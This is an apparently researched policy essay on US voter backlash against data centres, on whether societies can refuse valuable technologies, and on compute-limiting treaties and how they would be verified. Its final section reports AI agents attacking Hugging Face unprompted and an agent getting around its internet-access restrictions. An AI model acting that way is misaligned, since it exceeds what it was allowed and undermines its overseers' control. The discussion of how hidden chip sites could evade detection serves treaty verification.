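American opinion turned against data centres within about a year. In a September 2025 poll, 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby (Fortune, 2025). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by August 2026 opinion had gone from cautiously optimistic to largely negative, and that the main worries were electricity bills, water and jobs. Support fell among voters of both parties (Capstone's *This Year’s Governors Races Will Give Data Center Investors a Message*, 2026). In a University of Houston poll in October, 79 per cent of likely Texas voters wanted a limit on the number of data centres (HeadTopics' *Gina Hinojosa prohíbe centros de datos en Texas*). The polls asked different questions, so the percentages don't measure the size of the change.

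A community can have good reason to refuse a project that would make the country richer. Imagine a data centre that earns its owners $500 million a year after paying $20 million in tax to a county of 50,000 people, or $400 per resident. The 2,000 people who live closest each lose the equivalent of $15,000 a year through noise, damaged wells and lower house prices, or $30 million in total. The county as a whole is $10 million a year worse off, so it should refuse, even though the country would gain $490 million a year.

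The developer in this example could easily afford to pay the neighbours their full $30 million. But the neighbours would have to believe the promise, and they often can't find out what they are being asked to accept. An activist in Spokane told Ford that she couldn't get a simple answer about how much water or electricity a data centre would use. Hinojosa wants to stop developers from using non-disclosure agreements, and she complained during her campaign that "the people have no say".

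Some of the losses are also hard to price. PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* describes an alliance between conservative ranchers and farmers and left-leaning environmental groups, all worried about drought, pollution and disappearing farmland. In New Mexico, they have focused on Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI. Someone who wants her valley to remain farmland may not change her mind for any amount of money.

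Data centres create local jobs, but fewer than the industry's advocates claim, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Still, President Trump has said he would "absolutely want" one if he were a mayor, because he considers the jobs and taxes enormous.

Data Center Watch reports that candidates in several states have blamed their defeats on their support for a data centre. They may be wrong about why they lost, but other candidates will avoid the risk anyway. Nathan Small, a New Mexico legislator and early backer of Project Jupiter, now supports a moratorium.

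### What developers can offer

The simplest offer a developer can make is to pay for the electricity system its data centre needs. Some states now require this. According to McGuireWoods, Governor Josh Shapiro's order of 18 August requires developers in Pennsylvania to fund their own energy infrastructure and get local approval before the state issues permits. From January, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and post collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. For a 1 GW site, the collateral could reach $1.5 billion, which would help protect other customers if the site closed early.

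Rystad Energy thinks requirements like these will affect construction for longer than the pauses will, because a developer without a firm customer can't easily make a 14-year commitment. The requirements should therefore eliminate many speculative projects but leave serious ones in place.

It is less clear that minimum bills for large power customers reduce opposition. Georgia's utility regulator has let the main power company set them for customers above 100 MW since January 2025. In November 2026, Georgians still elected a governor who wants "a pause on all new construction", and the Democrats won a majority on the regulator. The rule didn't end the opposition, perhaps because it was too weak or because voters paid little attention to it.

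Generating power on site reduces demand on the grid but can lead to complaints about pollution. About half of the capacity planned in Texas would be at data centres that generate some or all of their own power. A gas plant needs an air permit, and Thomas points out that the offices that issue them often answer to the governor. In Memphis, where pollution rose near xAI's turbines, the city council split 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium in October 2026 and then passed a 135-day pause by 7–5.

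Most states exempt data centres from sales tax, giving up part of the tax revenue that should be the best argument for accepting them (Fortune, 2026). Arizona agreed to suspend its exemption for three years. The state approved 107 applications for the tax break before the suspension began (Boan, 2026, *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*).

Maine offers some evidence that a visible local benefit can protect a project. Its governor vetoed a statewide pause when legislators wouldn't exempt the redevelopment in Jay. Several politicians who want a pause have set terms that a rich developer could meet. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, wants data centres to use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the New Mexico legislators who proposed a moratorium in July, worries that politicians who joined the cause late will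 use it to weaken the rules that follow.

### When local refusals would limit the whole country

If the nine states in Thomas's count permanently refused all their planned data centres, the rest of the country would still have about 228 GW of planned capacity. Developers started building 38 GW in the past 12 months, so the remaining plans would last six years at that pace. If only 40 per cent of that capacity were realistic, roughly the share Rystad Energy expects of the projects announced for 2027 to 2030, it would last less than two and a half years. Developers would also look for new sites in that time.

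Refusals would limit the national total only if they spread to most places with available power and lasted for years. Pauses that expire once a legislature has written new rules won't limit it unless those rules make most projects impossible. Refusals would also have to cover approved projects to have much effect this decade, since 58 GW is already under construction.

Refusals might spread because of the movement of projects Shulman describes. When one city turns a project away, its neighbours may expect it to come to them next. Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega data centers" a week after the November election, although nobody had applied to build one there. A state that pauses also loses less investment if the alternatives have paused too. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes candidates in both parties hurrying to distance themselves from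 projects their own leaders had courted.

But the fewer places accept data centres, the more each can charge. In the earlier example, the owner of 1 GW of idle chips loses about $4 billion a year. It could offer a county of 50,000 people $1 billion, or $20,000 per resident, to open a year sooner and still be far better off. Some counties would surely accept. Shulman's argument is strongest here, because if nearly everywhere else refused, the last place willing to accept would earn much more than Virginia does today.

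A county can take that offer only if its state allows it. Local bans leave developers with thousands of other places to try, although Aton notes that lobbying hundreds of local governments adds time and cost. A statewide pause rules out every county in the state at once, so a national limit would require agreement among dozens of governments instead of thousands. The federal government can offer developers its own land, as it has done at the sixteen sites it chose for rapid construction.

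Congress could pass a national moratorium, which would leave developers no state to move their projects to. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, and members have introduced moratorium bills in both chambers, according to McGuireWoods. The Democrats won both chambers in November, but most of their winning candidates for governor campaigned on making data centres pay their grid costs, not on stopping them. The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) reports that Trump's administration treats expanding data centres as a national priority. He would therefore probably veto a moratorium, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even if the law passed, developers could build in other countries, at least as long as the United States let them take their chips abroad.

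## Historical cases of technologies held back

If one country passes a moratorium, developers can still build in others. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil think history shows that the world as a whole will never refuse something as valuable as full automation. Their essay defends technological determinism, the view that physical constraints and incentives largely determine which technologies appear and roughly when, and that choice hardly matters. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

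The three founders of Mechanize stand to benefit from convincing engineers that nobody can prevent automation, but their historical evidence still needs an answer.

### Inventions that arrive together

Part of that evidence is that independent inventors often reach the same result at almost the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered how to make aluminium by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in a molten mineral. British and German engineers ran the first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If one inventor had given up, the other would still have produced the invention. The essay adds that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI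 trained GPT-4 two years later.

The essay also argues that isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on grids, currency and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

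Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that the Aztecs are a poor example. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never built carts, though they could have pushed them by hand. The Romans' recipe for concrete disappeared for nearly two thousand years. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which develops AI meant to assist individuals rather than replace them.

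Other inventions came long after they were possible. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) notes that people had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, according to Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time, and no one was trying to hold penicillin back.

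Inventors do converge on the same inventions, but often much further apart in time than the telephone story suggests. An eleven-year gap is short in the history of medicine, but an error that large would make any forecast of data centres in 2030 useless.

Barnett and colleagues argue that a society can delay, but not forgo, technologies that give adopters "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They don't claim that people adopt every possible technology.

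### Five disputed cases

Both sides rely on much the same examples.

| Technology | Who restricted it | How long | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian nuclear power | Italy and Germany by closing their plants, American regulators by raising costs | Italy since a 1987 referendum, Germany since a 2011 decision | Coal, gas, hydroelectric, wind and solar power | Other countries still build reactors |
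| Nuclear weapons | Governments, through a treaty and their own decisions | Treaty in force since 1970 | Protection from a nuclear-armed ally | Nine countries have them |
| Human cloning | Many national governments, without a binding world treaty | About 30 years | Ordinary reproduction and fertility treatment | No confirmed birth |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops | The European Union and most of its members | Since the late 1990s | Ordinary seed, and imports | Farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares |
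| Strong encryption | The US government, through export rules and a plan to keep spare keys | Most of the 1990s | Weaker encryption | Worldwide use |

People who think societies can refuse a useful technology most often cite nuclear power. American safety rules made plants ten times as expensive to build, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa's summary of his research group's case studies. Another AI Impacts page, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that countries that held back nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, mostly because coal and gas pollute the air.

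Shulman gave 80,000 Hours two reasons why nuclear power is a poor guide to AI. First, its benefits were modest. France gets cheap, clean electricity from its reactors, but countries without reactors didn't become poor or lose the Cold War. Second, a few willing countries couldn't supply everyone else. France had no way to send its electricity around the world, and the electricity wasn't cheap enough to turn into hydrogen or liquid fuel and ship. By contrast, a regulatory haven with an automated economy could sell its output abroad and keep growing.

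Shulman's second reason applies well to data centres, since a fibre cable can carry an AI's work across an ocean for almost nothing. His first is less convincing, because officials have to decide on the data centres before transformative AI exists. If they refuse today, they give up some tax revenue, a share in present-day AI and a chance of something much larger. That loss is closer to giving up a nuclear plant than his comparison implies.

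He makes the same two points about GM crops, but the soya trade doesn't fit the second. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and most of its members still don't let farmers grow them. Yet Europe imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya products a year, mostly for animal feed, and most of that soya is genetically modified. A few willing countries in the Americas quite easily supplied what Europe wouldn't grow. A country that banned data centres while its residents went on using AI would be relying on other countries in much the same way.

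Nuclear weapons are the best supporting example for Barnett and colleagues' argument. These weapons are vastly more powerful than the alternatives, and every great power either built them or joined an alliance with a country that had. However, Maas reports that countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Shulman argues that they did so because an ally's protection was an adequate substitute. This explanation fits Germany and Japan, but it fits Sweden and Switzerland less well because they gave up their programmes while formally neutral.

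How reassuring the nuclear precedent is depends on what people want to prevent. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries probably made nuclear war less likely, but the same limit on giant data centres might not reduce the world's computing power at all, because developers could put all of it in those nine countries.

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. But the group argues that cloning would take many decades to give a country any advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. Grace points out that countries have also almost entirely avoided genetically modifying humans, without any explicit agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

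Human cloning is weak evidence against the view that economic pull makes a technology unavoidable. The clone of a brilliant engineer would need at least twenty years to grow up and train, few people want cloning, and it often goes wrong in animals. But it does show that countries can maintain similar bans for decades without a treaty when most people find a technology repellent.

Encryption software is a technology that people can copy. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under export rules, and proposed a device called the Clipper Chip that would let officials read protected messages. The essay says these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. It also says the government prosecuted developers, but the best-known investigation, of the programmer Phil Zimmermann, ended in 1996 without charges. His supporters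 had published his program as a printed book, which people could legally take abroad and scan back into a computer.

Britain's nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery failed because smugglers could carry the designs. Governments could find a trained AI model just as hard to contain because it is a file, but copying a file is not enough to reproduce a 1 GW data centre.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

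Grace lists many more technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that people have pursued far more slowly than they could, because of worries about safety or ethics. Her examples include fracking, geoengineering, recreational drugs, some genetic research, and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces that are "feebler than commonly thought".

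Most of her examples are delays. Researchers eventually resumed the strep A trials, and fracking transformed American gas production even though several countries ban it. Barnett and colleagues could accept nearly the whole list without changing their conclusion.

AI Impacts, the group Grace leads, has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials in more depth. It looked for "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as situations in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others.

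One form of geoengineering would spray particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts estimates the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at $1 billion to $10 billion, so the benefit would be at least 100 times the cost. Scientists and campaigners have nevertheless prevented most experiments. One argument against the experiments is that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but this is hard to show without experiments.

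In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. AI Impacts estimates that the lost time was worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives. Researchers ran the first challenge trial of a covid vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

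Korzekwa doubts that anyone's incentive was as large as these sums. Most of the benefit of an earlier vaccine would have gone to the public, and the manufacturer couldn't have charged for it. He thinks the real incentive in these cases could have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to economic incentives. He expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear plants could.

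Korzekwa observes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but usually not for blocking something useful. A permit office considering a data centre has the same incentive if the neighbours vote locally and the customers live elsewhere.

### Could any case refute the rule?

Drago objects that the essay's claim changes halfway through. At first the claim is that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later it covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because whether an advantage counts as decisive depends on whether people developed the technology.

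The rule can be tested, but only if someone judges the advantage before knowing what happened. Challenge trials are a reasonable test. The benefit was large and would have come within months, and a government that vaccinated its people sooner would have kept much of it. A defender of the rule could answer that saving a month isn't overwhelming, or that drug companies made the decision and couldn't collect the benefit. Each such condition makes the rule more believable but means it applies to fewer technologies. If the advantage must be quick, overwhelming, impossible to get any other way and available to the person deciding, nuclear weapons are the main example left.

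The rule would be false if AI tripled incomes within ten years in the countries that allowed it, and a great power still refused it for the following ten. But nobody can start this test until AI has produced an overwhelming advantage, and by then someone will have built the data centres. The rule may be a good guide to whether countries would adopt transformative AI once it worked, but it is much less useful for predicting whether investors and officials will accept the construction that comes first, when the advantage is still a forecast.

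The choice of cases can also make refusal look rarer than it was. If people built 60 of 100 possible technologies and refused 40, and historians described 90 per cent of those built but only 20 per cent of those refused, the record would contain 54 built technologies and 8 refusals. Refusal would seem to happen 13 per cent of the time instead of 40.

Maas believes the historical record is skewed because people remember the weapons that states built and mostly forget the ones they abandoned. His examples of abandoned weapons include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

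Some of these technologies probably wouldn't have been built even without restraint. Maas acknowledges that engineers gave up on some projects because they seemed impractical or too expensive, and that these are hard to separate from cases of real restraint. Grace's list has the opposite bias, since she was looking for examples of restraint. We therefore can't use either collection to estimate how likely people are to refuse a valuable technology. The examples do refute the strongest version of determinism, in which refusal never happens.

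Maas is also cautious about applying the history to AI. He thinks countries have found it easier to abandon projects that were long and uncertain with nothing to sell in the meantime, that belonged to a single institution, or that the public disliked. AI companies already have paying customers and compete with one another. But public opinion has changed since he wrote in 2022, at least in American states where voters now want limits on data centres.

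### What a delay can change

Barnett and colleagues accept that delay is possible, so the argument depends partly on how much a delay is worth. Grace describes a habit of treating any temporary pause as if it lasted no time at all.

In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller criticises the essay from a more sympathetic position. He considers himself a technological determinist and thinks that how a society produces things explains a great deal about it. But he points out that plenty of the world's water isn't in the ocean, and some of it has been frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, the Amish still live without much modern technology, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult.

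Keller also argues that how a transition happens matters even when its outcome is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, in his view, but Canada gained its independence slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. He doesn't want the United States to stop AI on its own, and he worries about people who would die while waiting for safer cars or better medicine. But he holds people who speed up a transition responsible for its speed, even if someone else would eventually have brought it about.

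Mechanize is recruiting people to bring about automation, which Drago thinks would be unnecessary if its founders believed automation was inevitable. That goes a little too far, because they could believe it will certainly happen and still want it sooner. But if a few more engineers can bring the date forward, the date depends on people's choices, and other people's choices can delay it.

A delay can also become self-sustaining. Until around 1970, nuclear reactors got cheaper as companies built more of them. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Korzekwa thinks this is one reason nuclear power still struggles to compete. Data centres might be less vulnerable to this effect, since developers could keep learning elsewhere and improving their software on the chips they had.

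Meanwhile, people can develop an alternative. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years when it couldn't compete with coal and which is now often cheaper. He hopes specialised AI systems and assistants that individuals control will similarly take the place of systems that replace workers. Barnett and colleagues could reply that full automation, unlike coal, has no substitute. Drago admits that his alternative is speculative. It would reduce the demand for giant data centres only if it needed less compute, and billions of personal assistants might not.

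Some critics of the essay add that people's ability to coordinate can change. No international agency inspected nuclear material before 1957, but one now does so in most of the world. Countries that can't agree to restrain a technology at first might manage it ten years later, once they have inspectors and some practice. Their ability to coordinate can also get worse, so waiting doesn't guarantee an agreement.

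### Inventing something and building it

Simultaneous invention shows that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention, but it is weaker evidence about whether very large construction projects can be stopped. Hall discovered his aluminium process in a woodshed at his family's home, and nobody had to give him permission or even know about it. Making aluminium in quantity took so much electricity that his company moved production to Niagara Falls in 1895 to use the new hydroelectric plant. The move made the business easy to locate for anyone who wanted to interfere with it.

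Preventing the construction of AI infrastructure also means stopping fewer actors than preventing a discovery does. If 10,000 people could make a discovery, persuading 99 per cent of them to give up still leaves 100. Perhaps ten companies could pay for a $200 billion cluster of chips. Each would need land, a power supply, permits and a large order from a very small number of chip suppliers, and failing to get any one of these could stop the project.

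Korzekwa thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better to AI if powerful systems require large facilities and equipment that governments can easily track. But he warns that a data centre training an AI may look just like one updating a search engine, while a half-built reactor is unmistakable. This resemblance matters only if officials want to stop the dangerous data centres without stopping all large ones.

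If several groups can work out how to train a powerful model at around the same time, several will probably want to build the data centres for it, and secrecy won't protect the first group's lead for long.

Visibility also does not stop a project when the government is building it. During the Second World War, the American government moved families off their land in Tennessee and built huge plants there to enrich uranium, without telling most of the workers what they were making. No county could have blocked the plants. If governments come to see data centres the way the American government saw those plants, permits will matter much less than they do for private developers today.

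### Views of history

Fisher and Severini find that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are mostly about history and technological change, and only partly about AI. They argue that technical knowledge can't settle the assumptions about machine intelligence and exponential progress that strong believers rely on, or the question of how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. Their paper doesn't discuss the Mechanize essay.

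Their clearest example is a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that people will merge with machines in the 2040s, and Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves. Modis supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's best-known book. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the data, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. The two curves look alike until the levelling begins. Modis's method can fail too. In 2005 he expected internet use to settle at around 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans now use it.

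Barnett and Drago agree that countries restricted nuclear power and that several built the bomb. They disagree about two things that more facts about chips won't resolve: which of these cases AI resembles, and whether a thirty-year refusal to use a technology is an exception to the pattern of eventual adoption or just an early stage of it.

Fisher and Severini write about a technology that doesn't exist, whereas developers are now applying for permits to build data centres, and some places are refusing them. Researchers could gather useful evidence by tracking what happens to the refused projects, without having to settle how history as a whole unfolds.

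## Agreements between governments or developers to limit construction

A country that stopped building data centres while a rival carried on could lose jobs and taxes. If AI became as capable as its developers hope, the rival could also end up with a much larger economy and far better weapons. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that even a few decades' lead in military technology can be decisive. In the first Gulf War, he said, Iraq suffered hundreds of times as many casualties as the coalition, largely because the coalition's guided weapons hit their targets so reliably.

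### Two rivals who want to win

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build the data centres for transformative AI. If neither builds, each scores 0. If only one builds, it dominates its rival and gains 4, while the rival, now militarily helpless, loses 10. If both build, neither dominates, but each loses 2 from the cost and danger of the race.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
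| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 4 |
| A builds | 4, −10 | −2, −2 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by building whether or not B builds. It gets 4 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −2 instead of −10 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and end up with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by holding back.

The numbers are invented, but they reflect Shulman's view that each bloc would dislike being helpless more than it would like being dominant. He thinks this leaves a lot of room for deals. If a race gave each country an even chance of dominating the other, each would lose 3 on average, so both should be willing to call it off.

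They would still need a way to catch cheats. Suppose A promises to hold back and then builds in secret. If B never finds out, A gets 4. If B finds out early enough to start building too, both get −2. If the chance of being caught in time is d, A can expect

4(1 − d) − 2d = 4 − 6d

from cheating, which is worse than keeping the promise if d is above two-thirds. Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat, even between countries that care only about winning, but they do have to catch most of them early.

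### Two rivals who also fear AI

The choice changes if both governments think they could lose control of the AI they build. Suppose a loss of control in either country would lower each government's score by 60, and the chance of this is 10 per cent if one country builds and 20 per cent if both do. On average, each score then falls by 6 if one country builds and by 12 if both do.

| | B holds back | B builds |
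|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −16, −2 |
| A builds | −2, −16 | −14, −14 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does, but would still build if B built. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable. With these scores, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If being helpless scored −20 instead of −10, A would have to be 86 per cent sure that B would hold back.

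Inspections can provide much of that confidence. If each side had an 80 per cent chance of catching the other in time, A could reasonably hold back even if it thought B was only about 3 per cent likely to be honest, because B could rarely get ahead by cheating.

The result depends on how dangerous the governments believe AI to be. If they thought both risks were half as large, 5 per cent from a single builder and 10 per cent from a race, building alone would score 1, compared with 0 for mutual restraint. Against a rival that was building, a country would score −8 by building too and −13 by holding back. Each country would therefore do better by building, whatever the other did, and the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

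A pause by only the United States and China would also leave other countries free to continue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it using methods like today's, has drafted a treaty to prevent that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

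### How far Shulman thinks restraint could go

Shulman has "reasonable hope" that countries won't develop AI as fast as possible. He says even someone who wants fast growth might accept an economy that doubles every year instead of every month. He is more doubtful about severe limits, because voters would demand further growth if they knew it would soon cure fatal diseases. Either kind of slowdown would also need a deal among all the great powers.

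He thinks governments should prepare early. Tracking chips, negotiating a treaty and testing its enforcement would take years, while AI that did its own research might double in ability every few months.

The slowdown he describes would come once AI was already transforming the economy, by which time many of the data centres would have been built. An agreement to prevent their construction would have to come earlier. At that stage, governments would have less reason to fear a rival's AI, which would make it easier to hold back, but they would also have less reason to fear their own AI and therefore less reason to limit construction.

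### What inspectors would count

An agreement could control large data centres and advanced chips. The data centres are hard to hide because they are visible from space and draw a lot of power, and the chips are hard to replace because they come from very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for such agreements. It divides enforcement into keeping monitored sites within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips.

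MIRI's draft agreement would require owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them at declared sites. Governments would have 120 days to list these clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give two weeks' notice. Inspectors would monitor the chips at the sites and could order them switched off if they couldn't tell what the chips were doing. Chip factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

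The United States and China would run the agreement together, each with a veto. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both countries' inspectors, and larger runs would be illegal. Countries that refused to join would be denied chips and could face sanctions or, if they persisted, attempts to disrupt their work.

In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) had already proposed a worldwide limit on training. He and several colleagues later suggested specific limits in *A Narrow Path*. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these with the limits in MIRI's draft, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The last column converts the limits on processing speed into numbers of H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

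| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Processing speed banned above |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | No limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Not given | No limit |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 100,000 H100s |

Recent leading models took around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so the two stricter proposals would have banned them and the other two would have required a licence.

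A limit on training doesn't necessarily limit construction. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI and factories keep making chips, though its governing council could cap annual production. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025. If training stopped, OpenAI could use that half to serve customers, and would still have reason to build more if demand kept growing. Demand might level off without better models, but the treaty wouldn't guarantee that.

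Limits on processing speed would directly affect data centres if they applied to each site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs up to 170 MW, about a seventh of what Amazon's New Carlisle data centre draws. Developers could respond by building many smaller sites, so a firm limit on total processing speed would also need a cap on chip production.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a similar gap. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent because it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. Like gigawatt data centres, battleships were expensive, slow to build and difficult to conceal. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build those instead. The limits on large ships held for about 14 years, until Japan's withdrawal ended them after 1936, and 14 years would be a long time in AI.

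### Hidden sites and better algorithms

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already track new chips reliably because so few factories make them. They expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail first. Satellites can use large cooling equipment to identify data centres above about 10 MW, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every site above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and looks like any other air-conditioned building.

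These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government did try, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders could entirely rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide have unidentified owners.

The strictest limits are the hardest to verify because a hidden site can exceed them soonest. At the speed Meta's chips achieved when training Llama 3.1 405B, a site with 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, but would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 H100s, it would reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months.

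Even a site with 100,000 H100s would be small by 2026 standards. Governments could verify an agreement not to build gigawatt data centres much more easily than an agreement not to train dangerous AI, because cheating on that scale would be obvious. Anyone who says that nobody could stop the largest sites therefore has to argue that governments wouldn't agree to stop them.

Better algorithms weaken a training limit over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so MIRI's limit would no longer prevent it. Their draft would therefore also ban some AI research and verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They dislike this part but consider it necessary. The research ban would be more intrusive than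 counting chips, and a government that wanted only to limit data centres wouldn't need it.

A country could also withdraw from an agreement. If it still had its chips, it could restart training quickly, whereas rebuilding the chips and factories from nothing might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would still let countries keep their chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on the threat of enforcement to deter withdrawal.

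They concede that no government is yet willing to sign such a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out law, commerce and national sovereignty, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Problems in any of these areas could defeat a technically sound agreement.

### What export controls have achieved

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. These controls probably explain part of the gap in computing power between the two countries, but American companies have also spent far more than Chinese companies.

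The controls haven't stopped Chinese developers from competing. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the leading American systems in early 2025, and later that year MIRI estimated the American lead at six months. The controls have also given China a reason to make its own chips. Scher and colleagues describe China's chip industry as emerging but already producing some notable AI chips.

American policy also has exceptions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the government has licensed some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, a more advanced chip than the H100. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

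Export controls have probably done little to reduce total construction. With chips in short supply, those that Nvidia can't sell to Chinese companies go to other buyers. The controls mostly affect where data centres are built, which matters for Shulman's regulatory havens. The United Arab Emirates can offer land, power and permits, but it can't fill a data centre with Nvidia chips without the American government's permission, so a haven like this can offer an escape from American rules only while that government allows it.

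Export controls on chips could give governments practice in verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how to check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The method is new and doesn't require anyone to enter the building where the chip is kept. The paper suggests that governments could later use the same tools to monitor an international AI agreement.

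### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

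There is no sign that these pauses reduced construction. The four largest builders together kept increasing their spending, and the third-quarter dip in construction starts probably came too soon for the pauses to have caused it. A company that pauses training still has to pay for its data centres, and it can use many of the idle chips to serve customers.

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a longer slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by AI's growing role in building its own successors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

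He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. The agreement between companies needs government help because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce.

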